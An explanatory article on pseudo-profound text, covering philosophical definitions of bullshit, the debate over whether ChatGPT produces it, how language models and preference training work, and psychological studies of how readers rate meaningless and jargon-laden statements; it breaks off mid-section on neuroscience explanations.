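# Pseudo-profound text written by language models and how readers judge it

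## What is pseudo-profound text, and can a language model produce it?

Pseudo-profound text is writing that implies deep meaning or rigour it does not contain. It may be one sentence on a motivational poster or a twenty-page manuscript with equations and references. Philosophers have discussed such writing since the 1980s, mostly as "bullshit", which they use as a technical term. In 2015, psychologists began to measure how readers respond to meaningless sentences. The subject has become more pressing since language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it possible to produce fluent prose in the style of any discipline with almost no effort.

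Readers of pseudo-profound text can ask whether a machine wrote it, whether it is false, and whether it is empty, and answering one question does not settle the others. Emptiness is the hardest to define because writers on bullshit disagree about whether the fault lies in the person who produces the text or in the text itself.

### The speaker's attitude and the text itself

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestselling book in 2005, defines bullshit by the speaker's attitude toward the truth. In Frankfurt's account, liars have a view about what is true and try to lead the listener away from it, while bullshitters choose statements to suit a purpose and pay no attention to whether they are accurate. His main example is mild. Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge, told him after a tonsil operation that she felt like a dog that had been run over.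 Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal did feel bad, so she was not lying, but as Frankfurt reads the story, Wittgenstein was offended that she was not even trying to get the description right.

Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is defective only in how it was made. He adds that bullshitters hide their indifference to the truth and pretend to be trying to tell it, which matters for the later argument about machines.

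The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), took this as an account of everyday talk and offered a different one for academic prose. Cohen is concerned with unclarifiable text, which is obscure and cannot be replaced by a clear statement that is still recognisable as a version of the original. The author's state of mind is irrelevant. An honest person can believe and repeat an unclarifiable passage, and someone who sets out to write nonsense may produce good sense by accident. Cohen quotes a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar on dialectic and class struggle and calls it a paradigm of bullshit, but adds that Balibar is an honest thinker. He also gives a sufficient condition of unclarity, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding a "not" to a text leaves it exactly as plausible as before, the reader has grasped no claim in it. Good poetry might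 also be unclarifiable, so Cohen exempts unclarifiable text that is valuably suggestive.

Cohen's account has a weak point, which is that he declines to define "clear". According to Prospect magazine's summary of Frankfurt's reply, Frankfurt seized on this and said Cohen had defeated himself. The objection has some force for a dense page of Hegel, where competent readers disagree about whether it means anything. It is much weaker for a sentence that can be clearly paraphrased in many different ways, none better supported by the words than the others.

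Buekens and Boudry (2014), in *The Dark Side of the Loon*, describe a close relative of bullshit called obscurantism, which creates an appearance of depth where there is none. Bullshitters may speak clearly but not care whether what they say is true. Obscurantists claim to offer a serious insight into some elusive subject, but nobody can tell what the claim is. The paper's test case is the reception of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Interpreters have taken his term "the Other" to stand for society, the law, the mother, the analyst, language, a person's own body and the simulated world of the film *The Matrix*, and Buekens and Boudry find no concept that unites these uses. Some defenders reply that Lacan's prose has to be obscure because it imitates the unconscious, but this defence works only for people who already accept the theory. People accused of obscurantism are usually suspected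 of deliberate trickery, but Buekens and Boudry allow that they may have deluded themselves too, so obscurantism is defined by a fault in the content and doesn't require a bad motive.

The expression "pseudo-profound bullshit" comes from psychology. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, applied it to impressive-sounding assertions that pass for true and meaningful but are vacuous. They began from Frankfurt's account, but their working definition (something that implies but does not contain adequate meaning or truth) describes the text, not the speaker. Wilson (2025) discusses this mismatch in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity*. The test sentences came from random generators, so they count as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. But their random origin does not explain why people respond to them as they do, so Wilson thinks Cohen's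 notion suits the research better.

### What grammar adds

Pennycook and colleagues illustrate their definition with "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", a string of random buzzwords in grammatical order. They then scramble the same six words into "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". Both strings have the same lofty associations, but only the grammatical one looks like bullshit. The scrambled one is plain nonsense, and few readers would spend time on it.

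The difference is that grammar assigns roles. "Hidden meaning" is the thing that acts, "transforms" is the action, and "beauty" is the thing acted on. A reader who recognises this structure has reason to think that somebody wanted to communicate something, and starts looking for it. The reader might ask what the beauty was like before the transformation, or from whom the meaning is hidden, but nothing in the sentence helps answer either question.

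The last example, "Attention and intention are the mechanics of manifestation," is a tweet by Deepak Chopra, a physician and writer on spirituality whose Twitter feed also supplied the buzzwords for the generated sentence. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that the tweet's vagueness may show that Chopra aimed to impress at the expense of clarity, but the tweet alone cannot confirm that motive. They also say that they chose vague tweets on purpose and that these do not represent Chopra's work. A sympathetic reader might take the tweet to mean that paying attention to something and intending it will bring it about. If Chopra accepted that reading, the tweet would be clarifiable, and the objection to it would be that it is false or unsupported. The generated sentence has no comparable reading that anyone could defend.

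Difficult writing is not necessarily empty. Buekens and Boudry point to the philosopher Donald Davidson, whom many readers find difficult but few would call obscure. A clearer example is the mathematical theorem "Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence." It is opaque to someone without the training, but each term has a definition, and a newcomer who looks them up can try the theorem on an example. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on does not converge, but taking every second term, starting with the first, gives 1, 1, 1 and so on, which does. Study can supply the knowledge this reader lacked, but no amount of study would reveal how hidden meaning transforms beauty. Buekens and Boudry also note that very clear prose can conceal a lack of arguments.

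### Language models and older generators

A language model is a program trained to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next in a passage. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, gives the example "I knocked my pencil off of my", after which a model might assign 50% to "desk", 10% to "table" and 5% to "notebook". The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. During training, each token of real text incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The penalty would be about 0.7 if the real sentence ended in "desk" and about 3.0 if it ended in "notebook". Training lowers the average penalty by making small adjustments to billions of internal numbers, repeated over an enormous body of text. Landes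 concludes that such programs do not think or reason and merely produce probabilities. But the computation behind the probabilities can't be inferred from the form of the output. Predicting the next line of a correct proof, for example, takes more than a record of which words tend to occur together.

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a passage, but it does not yet answer questions helpfully. Developers close much of this gap with preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is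 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores, so a one-point lead means that raters prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The score represents what raters approve of, so it matches accuracy or depth only as far as raters can recognise them.

Programs that produce impressive nonsense are older and much simpler than today's language models. Pennycook and colleagues took their test sentences from two websites. One, Wisdom of Chopra, shuffles words from Chopra's tweets into grammatical sentences. The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words that its author, Seb Pearce, compiled by hand. With four slots to fill and a hundred words for each, a program of this type can produce a hundred million different sentences.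 SCIgen, which three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2005, extends the method to whole computer-science papers. Its rules expand "paper" into sections, sections into sentence patterns and patterns into jargon, and it adds graphs and a bibliography. It repeats an invented system name throughout the paper but otherwise fills each slot without regard to what the other sentences claim. A specialist who reads two consecutive paragraphs will notice that they are unrelated.

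A language model computes each token from the text so far, up to a limit that can now be as long as a book or longer. It can introduce a term in the opening paragraph, use it consistently ten pages later, and answer an objection that it raised in between. This ability helps it write both sound arguments and hollow ones. A model's essay can be empty even if every sentence is clear, because the statements may not support one another, whereas in template text the individual sentences are already vacuous. Cohen's list of unclarities already covered this case, since it includes unclarity about why one statement should support another.

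### The dispute over "ChatGPT is bullshit"

A language model can write empty text, and will do so on request. Whether it can *bullshit* is a separate question, because bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense requires a certain attitude. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does bullshit. In their terms, soft bullshit comes from a speaker who has no concern for truth but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about that. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, which is the concealment Frankfurt describes.

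They argue for the soft sense by cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. Much of that text will be true, since people write true sentences more often than chance would give, but its truth is a by-product. They conclude that in both cases ChatGPT produces text without concern for truth. They are more tentative about the hard sense, which would require treating the function of imitating a human speaker as a kind of intention to deceive. They acknowledge that a rock has no concern for truth either, but reply that rocks do not produce text that looks like assertion.

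Critics reply that a system without aims cannot be indifferent to anything. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an article on a Springer Nature community site, argues that Frankfurt's concept presupposes a speaker who has beliefs and takes a stance towards truth. On this view, calling a non-agent indifferent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Landes agrees that nothing in the program could care, but concludes that the models are therefore bullshitting. The disagreement is about what "indifferent" means. If it means only that concern is absent, the soft verdict follows almost immediately but is not very informative. If it describes someone who ought to care and does not, the verdict can apply only to an agent.

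Routledge argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that earlier replies did not fully meet the argument on its own terms. Routledge's shorter piece for *Times Higher Education*, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), makes two points against the argument. One is that bullshitting requires an ulterior purpose, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is hardly bullshitting, because the actor has no such purpose. This counts against the soft sense of bullshit, but less against the suggestion by Hicks, Humphries and Slater that the bullshitter may be the person using the program, such as a student who wants an essay to pass and does not care whether it is right.

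Routledge also argues that a device can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps a walker find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. The analogy doesn't show that a model cares about truth, since a compass doesn't, but it does show that not caring is a poor guide to reliability. This argument has become stronger as developers have started training models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and rewarding them for being correct.

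A definition based on the text does not require settling any of this, because whether a passage contains a claim that a reader can recover, and whether its steps support one another, does not depend on the inner life of whatever produced it. Cohen advised people in disputes to criticise the product, which is visible, and not the process, and his advice applies equally to machines. The two approaches also classify cases differently. A chatbot's correct recipe for bread is soft bullshit by the Glasgow argument but not bullshit by Cohen's standard. A court case that the chatbot invents is not bullshit by Cohen's standard either, because it is clear, though false. A text-based definition does not assign blame, so anyone who wants to hold a user or a company responsible for empty text will need a separate argument.

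The properties in the table can occur together, but each example has only the one beside it.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | A language model composed the words | A chatbot's clear and correct explanation of how a bicycle pump works |
| False | The text makes a clear claim, and the claim is wrong | A person writes: "The heart produces all mental activity." |
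| Badly written | There is a claim, but the wording gets in its way | A person writes: "Water, it boil in 100 degree Celsius, if pressure is of the sea level." |
| Empty | A reader can recover no definite claim | A manager's slogan: "Our values are the architecture of our becoming." |

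## Who finds empty statements profound?

Readers differ in how readily they see meaning in a grammatical string of buzzwords. Pennycook and colleagues measured these differences in four studies in a 2015 paper, and most later research uses their materials. The researchers told participants that they were interested in how people experience the profound and that the statements came from "relevant websites". Participants had to think about what each statement might mean and then rate it as 1 ("not at all profound"), 2 ("somewhat profound"), 3 ("fairly profound"), 4 ("definitely profound") or 5 ("very profound"). A person's average rating of the meaningless statements is their *bullshit receptivity*.

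### The four studies of 2015

In Study 1, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated the profundity of ten computer-generated sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The mean rating was 2.6, where 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 meant "fairly profound". The average rating was below 2 for 18.3% of the students and above 3 for 27.2%.

The students also took several tests of reasoning and knowledge, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Students who solved more puzzles tended to give the empty sentences lower ratings (r = −.33). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear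 relationship. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.33 means that in a random pair of students, the better puzzle-solver has the lower receptivity about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Receptivity had a similar correlation with vocabulary (−.37). Receptivity was higher among religious students (.27) and among those who took sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" to be literally true (.31).

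In Study 2, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed responses from 187 of them. On average, these participants rated twenty generated sentences 2.46 for profundity and ten of Deepak Chopra's vaguer tweets, shown without his name, 2.77. Ratings of the two sets were strongly correlated (r = .88), so the researchers merged them into one scale. The correlation is good evidence that both sets appeal to the same people, but weaker evidence that the tweets are equally empty, because someone who enjoys this vocabulary would rate both sets highly even if some of the tweets made a claim that readers could work out.

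For Study 3, the researchers added two kinds of meaningful statement. Ten were motivational quotations in plain language, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and ten were mundane facts, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Study 4 used ten generated sentences and ten motivational quotations.

| Study | Participants analysed | Statements | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
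| 1 | 279 | Generated sentences | 2.6 |
| 2 | 187 | Generated sentences | 2.46 |
| 2 | 187 | Chopra's tweets | 2.77 |
| 3 | 114 | Generated sentences and Chopra's tweets | 2.72 |
| 3 | 114 | Motivational quotations | 3.05 |
| 3 | 114 | Mundane facts | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | Generated sentences | 2.29 |
| 4 | 232 | Motivational quotations | 3.13 |

(The paper's participant counts for Study 4 do not quite agree. The figure of 232 fits its statistical tests.)

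In Study 3, the empty and vague items scored only a third of a point below the quotations but well over a point above the mundane facts. Participants evidently did not rate profundity by how much sense a statement made, since the mundane facts made sense. The gap between quotations and empty sentences was much wider in Study 4, at 0.84 points, perhaps partly because that study left out the tweets.

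The scale makes it difficult to tell from these averages how many people are fooled. Four of its five labels describe a statement as having some profundity, and no label means "this makes no sense". Someone who clicked at random would average 3. People might give a 2 just to be polite, and Pennycook and colleagues note that participants may assume that the statements in a psychology study are supposed to mean something. Carelessness could also affect the ratings. In Study 1, 35.4% of the students failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, although the results were similar without them. Comparisons between people and between kinds of statement are more informative than the averages.

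### Response bias and sensitivity

Pennycook and colleagues propose two reasons why someone might rate an empty sentence highly. One is response bias, a tendency to rate everything as deep. They connect this bias with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people must first accept a statement to understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. In an experiment by Gilbert and two colleagues, people whose attention was overloaded came to believe statements that the experimenters had marked as false. Those statements had clear meanings, however, so applying the theory to meaningless ones goes beyond what the experiment tested.

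The other proposed reason is that some readers don't notice that a vague sentence needs more scrutiny than a clear one. A reader with this problem might rarely praise what they read and still be unable to tell an empty sentence from a meaningful one.

Receptivity alone cannot separate these explanations, so the researchers also calculated *bullshit sensitivity*, which is a person's average rating of meaningful statements minus their average rating of meaningless ones. Suppose two readers, Anna and Ben, each rate four empty sentences and four motivational quotations. Anna gives the empty sentences 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the quotations 3, 3, 3 and 4. Her receptivity is 3.0 and her sensitivity is 3.25 − 3.0 = 0.25. Ben gives every empty sentence a 3, and the quotations 4, 4, 5 and 5. His receptivity is also 3.0, but his sensitivity is 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5, because he clearly prefers the meaningful statements.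 A third reader who gave everything a 1 would have the lowest possible receptivity but a sensitivity of zero, because they rated the meaningful statements no higher than the empty ones.

The ratings showed clear evidence of response bias. In Study 3, 46% of participants gave every mundane fact the lowest rating, but 22 people rated these facts unusually high, and they also rated the empty statements higher than other participants did. In Study 4, ratings of empty statements and of quotations correlated at .43.

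The evidence that analytic thinkers are better at detection is much weaker. Studies 2 to 4 measured analytic thinking with problems on which intuition misleads, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely (believing that it does is the gambler's fallacy). Scores on these problems had a correlation of .23 with sensitivity in Study 3. In the full sample of Study 4, the correlation was .10, which was not statistically significant. By the same bell-curve calculation, the more analytic person in a random pair would have the higher sensitivity about 57% of the time in Study 3 and 53% in Study 4.

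The correlation was so low in Study 4 because analytic participants rated both the quotations and the empty sentences lower (−.14 and −.21). Much of what looked like skill at spotting nonsense was therefore a general reluctance to call things profound. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that familiarity with Chopra's style may have obscured the result. Among the 134 participants who did not report knowing of him, the correlation was .19, which was barely significant. Excluding participants who knew of him also raised the correlation in Study 3 to .31. Their explanation may be right, but the reduced samples are small, and even the higher correlations leave most of the variation in sensitivity unexplained.

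In *Finding meaning in the clouds* (2019), Walker, Turpin and colleagues used the same kinds of statement with about 200 people in each of their first two experiments. The correlations between cognitive reflection and sensitivity, scored here so that higher means better detection, were .22 and .11, and the lower one was again not significant. The average of these two results and the two from 2015, weighted by sample size, is about .16. Analytic people are probably slightly better at telling empty sentences from meaningful ones.

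Walker and colleagues mainly studied a different trait, the tendency to see patterns in randomness. They showed participants sequences of ten random coin flips, such as HTHHTTTTHH, and asked how random or "determined" each one was. People who saw more design in the coin flips also found the empty sentences more profound (r = .35). The correlation with ratings of motivational quotations was only .17, so a general habit of giving high ratings does not fully explain the result. In their second experiment, participants who saw patterns in chaotic paintings were also more receptive to empty sentences, while those who saw patterns in paintings that really had a structure were slightly less receptive. Seeing patterns is normally useful, and Walker and colleagues regard receptivity as partly a side effect of it. Readers who are good at working out what a hard text means may also find meaning in a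 text that has none.

Separating bias from detection also changes what receptivity implies about people's other beliefs. In Study 4 of the 2015 paper, receptivity correlated with belief in the paranormal (.30), alternative medicine (.24) and conspiracy theories (.17). When Pennycook and colleagues used sensitivity instead, only the correlation with paranormal belief remained significant (−.21), while those for alternative medicine and conspiracy theories were −.08 and −.03. A readiness to give high ratings may account for much of the link between receptivity and these last two beliefs, since people who held either one also tended to rate the motivational quotations more highly.

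### Can a random sentence have a real meaning?

All these scores depend on researchers correctly identifying which statements are empty. In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Dalton (2016) questions whether they can. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for over a decade. The friend found it interesting, asked who had said it, and kept thinking about it after learning that a computer had generated it. Dalton explains that in Buddhism, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. A person who rates this sentence as profound might therefore have understood something. Zen riddles such as the sound of one hand clapping are also nonsense if read literally, and people have used them for centuries to unsettle habits of thought.

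Dalton does not defend every item. A generated sentence about gaining access to "the quantum soup itself" had no such effect, and Dalton accepts that the statements may be bullshit. But Dalton objects that the researchers decided this in advance from how the sentences were made, without asking how they affected readers who spent time on them. Dalton adds that some of the accompanying tests may penalise a style of thought more common in Eastern traditions.

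Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply in *It's still bullshit* that whether a statement is bullshit depends on how someone produces it, and that no reader's interpretation can change this. They had expected people to find meaning in the random sentences, because they wanted to measure that tendency. They also argue that the objection would undermine their method only if random sentences were as likely to seem meaningful and profound as sentences written to convey something. In Studies 3 and 4, participants rated the motivational quotations higher than the random sentences.

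If the objection were right and high ratings reflected real insight, reflective people should be better at finding it, especially in the sentences where it is easiest to find. The researchers tested this with the data from Study 2, comparing the five generated sentences with the highest ratings to the five with the lowest. The top group included "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth" (2.87), and the lowest-rated sentence was "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" (2.16). Analytic thinking correlated more negatively with ratings of the top five (−.36) than with ratings of the bottom five (−.23), so analytic participants were especially unimpressed by the sentences that other people liked best.

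This reply is a reasonable answer to the idea that the people who gave high ratings were the deeper readers. It is less decisive about Dalton's own experience, because the sentences that most people like at a glance aren't necessarily the ones worth an hour's contemplation. The reply also relies on Frankfurt's definition, which leaves open whether the sentences are empty.

Cohen's test of whether a text can be clarified addresses that question more directly. Dalton's reading of "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is intelligible, but it comes from Buddhism, and the sentence does little to support it over other readings. If we reverse the sentence to "Infinite phenomena quiet wholeness", the same Buddhist ideas supply an equally good interpretation, that passing thoughts drown out the sense of unity. The reader therefore can't learn from the original sentence whether wholeness quiets phenomena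 or phenomena quiet wholeness. Dalton may still have gained something from contemplating it, but the ideas came from Dalton. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective participants may sometimes have found a meaning too, but given a low rating because they realised they had constructed it themselves.

### Nonsense in the language of physics

Many readers are wary of New Age vocabulary but might trust a sentence that sounds like science. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) investigated this in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, using three online studies with a total of 1,948 participants in the United States. They made scientific bullshit by replacing the central words of real physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary. One of the ten resulting statements refers to "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Participants rated how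 truthful each statement was, from 1 to 5, and also rated how profound the generated New Age sentences were.

In the study by Evans and colleagues, people who found the New Age sentences profound also tended to find the fake physics true, with a correlation of .60 between the two kinds of receptivity. The researchers had expected the two to be unrelated, or even opposed, because people who love science might scorn mysticism and vice versa. Part of the correlation could come from some people agreeing with anything, so the researchers counted how often participants agreed with both halves of opposed pairs of personality statements, such as being reserved and being outgoing. This habit correlated only weakly with either kind of receptivity (.16 and .18), and allowing for it did not change the pattern of results.

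The first two studies also included ten real laws. On average, participants rated the truthfulness of the real laws at 3.01 and the nonsense at 2.75. People who rated the nonsense as true also tended to rate the real laws as true (r = .62). Most participants apparently could not tell the two apart very well and relied on their general trust in such statements.

Low sensitivity with technical text may simply mean that the reader lacks the knowledge to check it, so it would be unfair to call this gullibility. One of the real laws is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that no cyclic process can take heat from a source at a single temperature and turn it into work with no other effect. Participants saw it in difficult wording, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the real statements may have been too hard to evaluate. Anyone can paraphrase a proverb about rain, but someone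 who doesn't know what a cyclic process is has no way to tell whether that law or the statement about the stiff photon is real.

In the third study, participants' basic scientific knowledge did not predict how truthful they found the nonsense. The study measured this knowledge with seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot. The link between the two kinds of receptivity was slightly weaker among people who scored higher. In the paper's regression, a rise of one standard deviation in New Age receptivity went with a rise of about 0.66 standard deviations in scientific receptivity among people who scored one standard deviation below the average on the quiz, and about 0.54 among people who scored one standard deviation above it. But the quiz tested only school science, and a physicist would presumably do much better with the fake laws.

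Belief in science, as distinct from knowledge of it, correlated weakly with higher ratings for the scientific nonsense (.12) and the real laws (.15). Social conservatives and people who trust their intuition were more receptive to both scientific and New Age nonsense, although these correlations were weaker for the scientific kind. For social conservatism, they were .18 for scientific nonsense and .29 for the New Age sentences. Conservatives in the sample also expressed less belief in science, so distrust of science as an institution evidently gave little protection against sentences that imitate it. Few of these correlations are large enough to predict how a particular person will respond.

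### The wider evidence, and readers who overrate themselves

Pennycook and colleagues used fairly small samples, so it matters whether other studies support their findings. Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues screened 451 articles for *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems* and ran twelve meta-analyses, each pooling the results for one trait. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* that the data came from 46 experiments in 26 articles, with more than 13,600 participants, mostly in Canada and the United States.

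The pooled results are consistent with the 2015 studies. Receptive people scored lower on cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability, and were more inclined to trust intuition and to hold religious, paranormal and conspiracy beliefs. Cognitive reflection had the strongest negative link with receptivity. The correlation between receptivity and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test was −.33 in the first of the 2015 studies, and −.37 and −.26 in the first two experiments by Walker and colleagues.

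Sepúlveda‐Páez and colleagues also found that receptive people gave higher ratings to motivational quotations and mundane statements, as response bias would predict. The meta-analyses concern receptivity, so they cannot show how much of reflective people's advantage comes from detecting empty statements and how much from rating all statements lower. A larger sample would make the correlation with receptivity more certain but would not separate these two explanations.

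Readers who are poor at detecting empty statements might compensate by being careful, but only if they knew they were poor at it. Vladimíra Čavojová, Jakub Šrol and Ivan Brezina studied whether people recognise this weakness in two samples of Slovak adults, with 596 and 433 people. Dolan (2025) describes the method in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*. Participants judged empty sentences and motivational quotations as "profound" or "not profound", then estimated how well they and other people had done. The researchers could compare these estimates with the real scores to measure overestimation (thinking one did better than one did) and overplacement (wrongly thinking one did better than others).

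People with low scores overestimated themselves the most and were the most likely to overrate themselves relative to others, while people with high scores tended to underestimate themselves. This pattern, known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, is often attributed to low scorers lacking the skill needed both to do the task and to judge their performance. But it would also appear if nobody could tell how well they did. If everyone guessed that they scored 14 on a twenty-item test, someone who scored 9 would overestimate by five points, and someone who scored 18 would underestimate by four. So the pattern may mean only that people are poor judges of their own ability at this task, which is still a practical problem because confident readers have little reason to slow down.

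Other results suggest that the confidence comes more from self-esteem than from verbal ability. Verbal ability predicted how well people did but explained little of how well they thought they did. People with higher self-esteem rated their own performance higher but were no more accurate. Čavojová and colleagues also found that participants who said they often bullshit others to persuade them were worse at recognising empty sentences, which counts against the common idea that people who bullshit are better at spotting it. People high in Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others, were a partial exception, as they reported more bullshitting but were better at detecting it.

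### From single sentences to whole texts

Nearly all of this research uses isolated sentences, where a reader only has to judge whether the words make a claim. A language model's essay can be empty even when each of its sentences is clear. To notice this, a reader has to remember what a term meant three pages earlier and check whether the conclusion follows. None of the tests described here requires either skill, so a high sensitivity score may be a poor measure of how well someone would judge such an essay.

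The missing context could affect the results in either direction. A longer text gives a careful reader more chances to find a contradiction. It also comes with reasons for trust that the experiments removed, such as an author's name, a respectable format and technical vocabulary. Readers tend to rate poems more highly, for example, when they believe a famous poet wrote them. Motivational quotations are also a poor stand-in for sound scholarship, because preferring proverbs to buzzwords is a different ability from preferring valid arguments to invalid ones.

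The other limitation is that most of the findings are correlations. Reflective people may give lower ratings because they think about the sentences, but careless answers could produce a similar correlation even if reflection had no effect on judgment. People who rush through an online survey will get puzzles wrong and may also click on the middle of the profundity scale. An experiment that changes how people read can test the causal claim. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, reports three studies in which people had to think critically about their reasons and be able to explain them. This lowered their receptivity to pseudo-profound sentences but not to scientific bullshit. Perhaps people who try to explain "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" notice that the sentence lacks meaning, whereas people who can't explain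 a sentence about photons can reasonably blame their own ignorance of physics.

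## How do ease of reading, jargon and authority sway judgement?

Readers who cannot check a claim can still judge it by how easy it is to read, how technical it sounds and who made it. Psychologists have tested all three influences, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people think better of a text when it is easy to read, but in others they do so after the experimenter adds irrelevant or meaningless material.

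### Why easy text seems truer

*Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to read and take in. This feeling can come from things unrelated to the content. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) mentions the contrast between print and background, legible handwriting or type, a clear recording and a familiar accent.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease of reading affects belief. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stand out on white, and others were in fainter green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading makes a statement seem truer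 even without repetition.

The effect was small, with a *d* of about 0.13. *d* is the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the easier condition is higher than a random score from the harder one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Repetition has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies in which people judged repeated and new statements, and found a *d* of 0.49, which corresponds to about 64%.

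In 2009, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed research on many things that make information easier to process, including clear print, simple pronunciation and earlier exposure to related ideas. They concluded that these affect judgement in similar ways. If so, experiments with coloured print give some indication of how smooth prose affects judgement.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found, however, that teaching participants to associate easily processed statements with falsehood could reverse the usual tendency to judge such statements true. The reversal was harder to achieve when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast. Readers evidently interpret ease according to what they have learned about it, so the same feeling could lead to different judgements in different settings.

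### Needlessly long words

Five experiments in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) suggest that complicated language usually makes a writer seem less intelligent. The paper also reports that 86.4% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to having used such language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

In Experiment 1, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer made the most complex versions by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and intermediate versions by replacing every third such word. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the original excerpts averaged 0.67, the intermediate versions −0.17 and the most complex versions −2.1.

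A thesaurus can also produce clumsy or wrong words, so the students may simply have disliked bad writing. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure in Experiment 3 and replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. If automatic replacement spoils a text, the simplified version should have received lower ratings. But students who read it rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original.

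Experiment 2 used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one more complex than the other. Half of the 39 students learned that Descartes was the author. They rated the author's intelligence at 6.5 after the simpler translation and 5.6 after the complex one. The other students gave lower ratings, 4.7 and 4.0, but the gap between the translations was similar.

The last two experiments changed only the print. Among 51 students, an awkward italic typeface lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. But in the other experiment, 27 students rated the author's intelligence higher when low toner made the print faint (5.0) than when the print was normal (4.0). Oppenheimer argues that everyone recognises low toner, so readers blamed the printer for their difficulty and then overcorrected in the author's favour.

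These results are weaker than they look. Oppenheimer reports the main comparison in each of the first four experiments as statistically significant, but the usual two-sided test gives p-values of about .09, .06, .05 and .10, against a conventional limit of .05. Four results in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, but the samples were small and all came from one university. Oppenheimer adds that Stanford students could probably work out what the long words meant, and that specialists might take a lack of jargon as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

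### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the best-known evidence for the opposite effect in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes their method. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding.

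Some participants saw these explanations with an added statement that brain scans had linked the curse of knowledge to circuitry in the frontal lobe. The statement adds nothing to the explanations, because naming a brain region does not explain why knowing a fact should distort a person's estimate of what others know.

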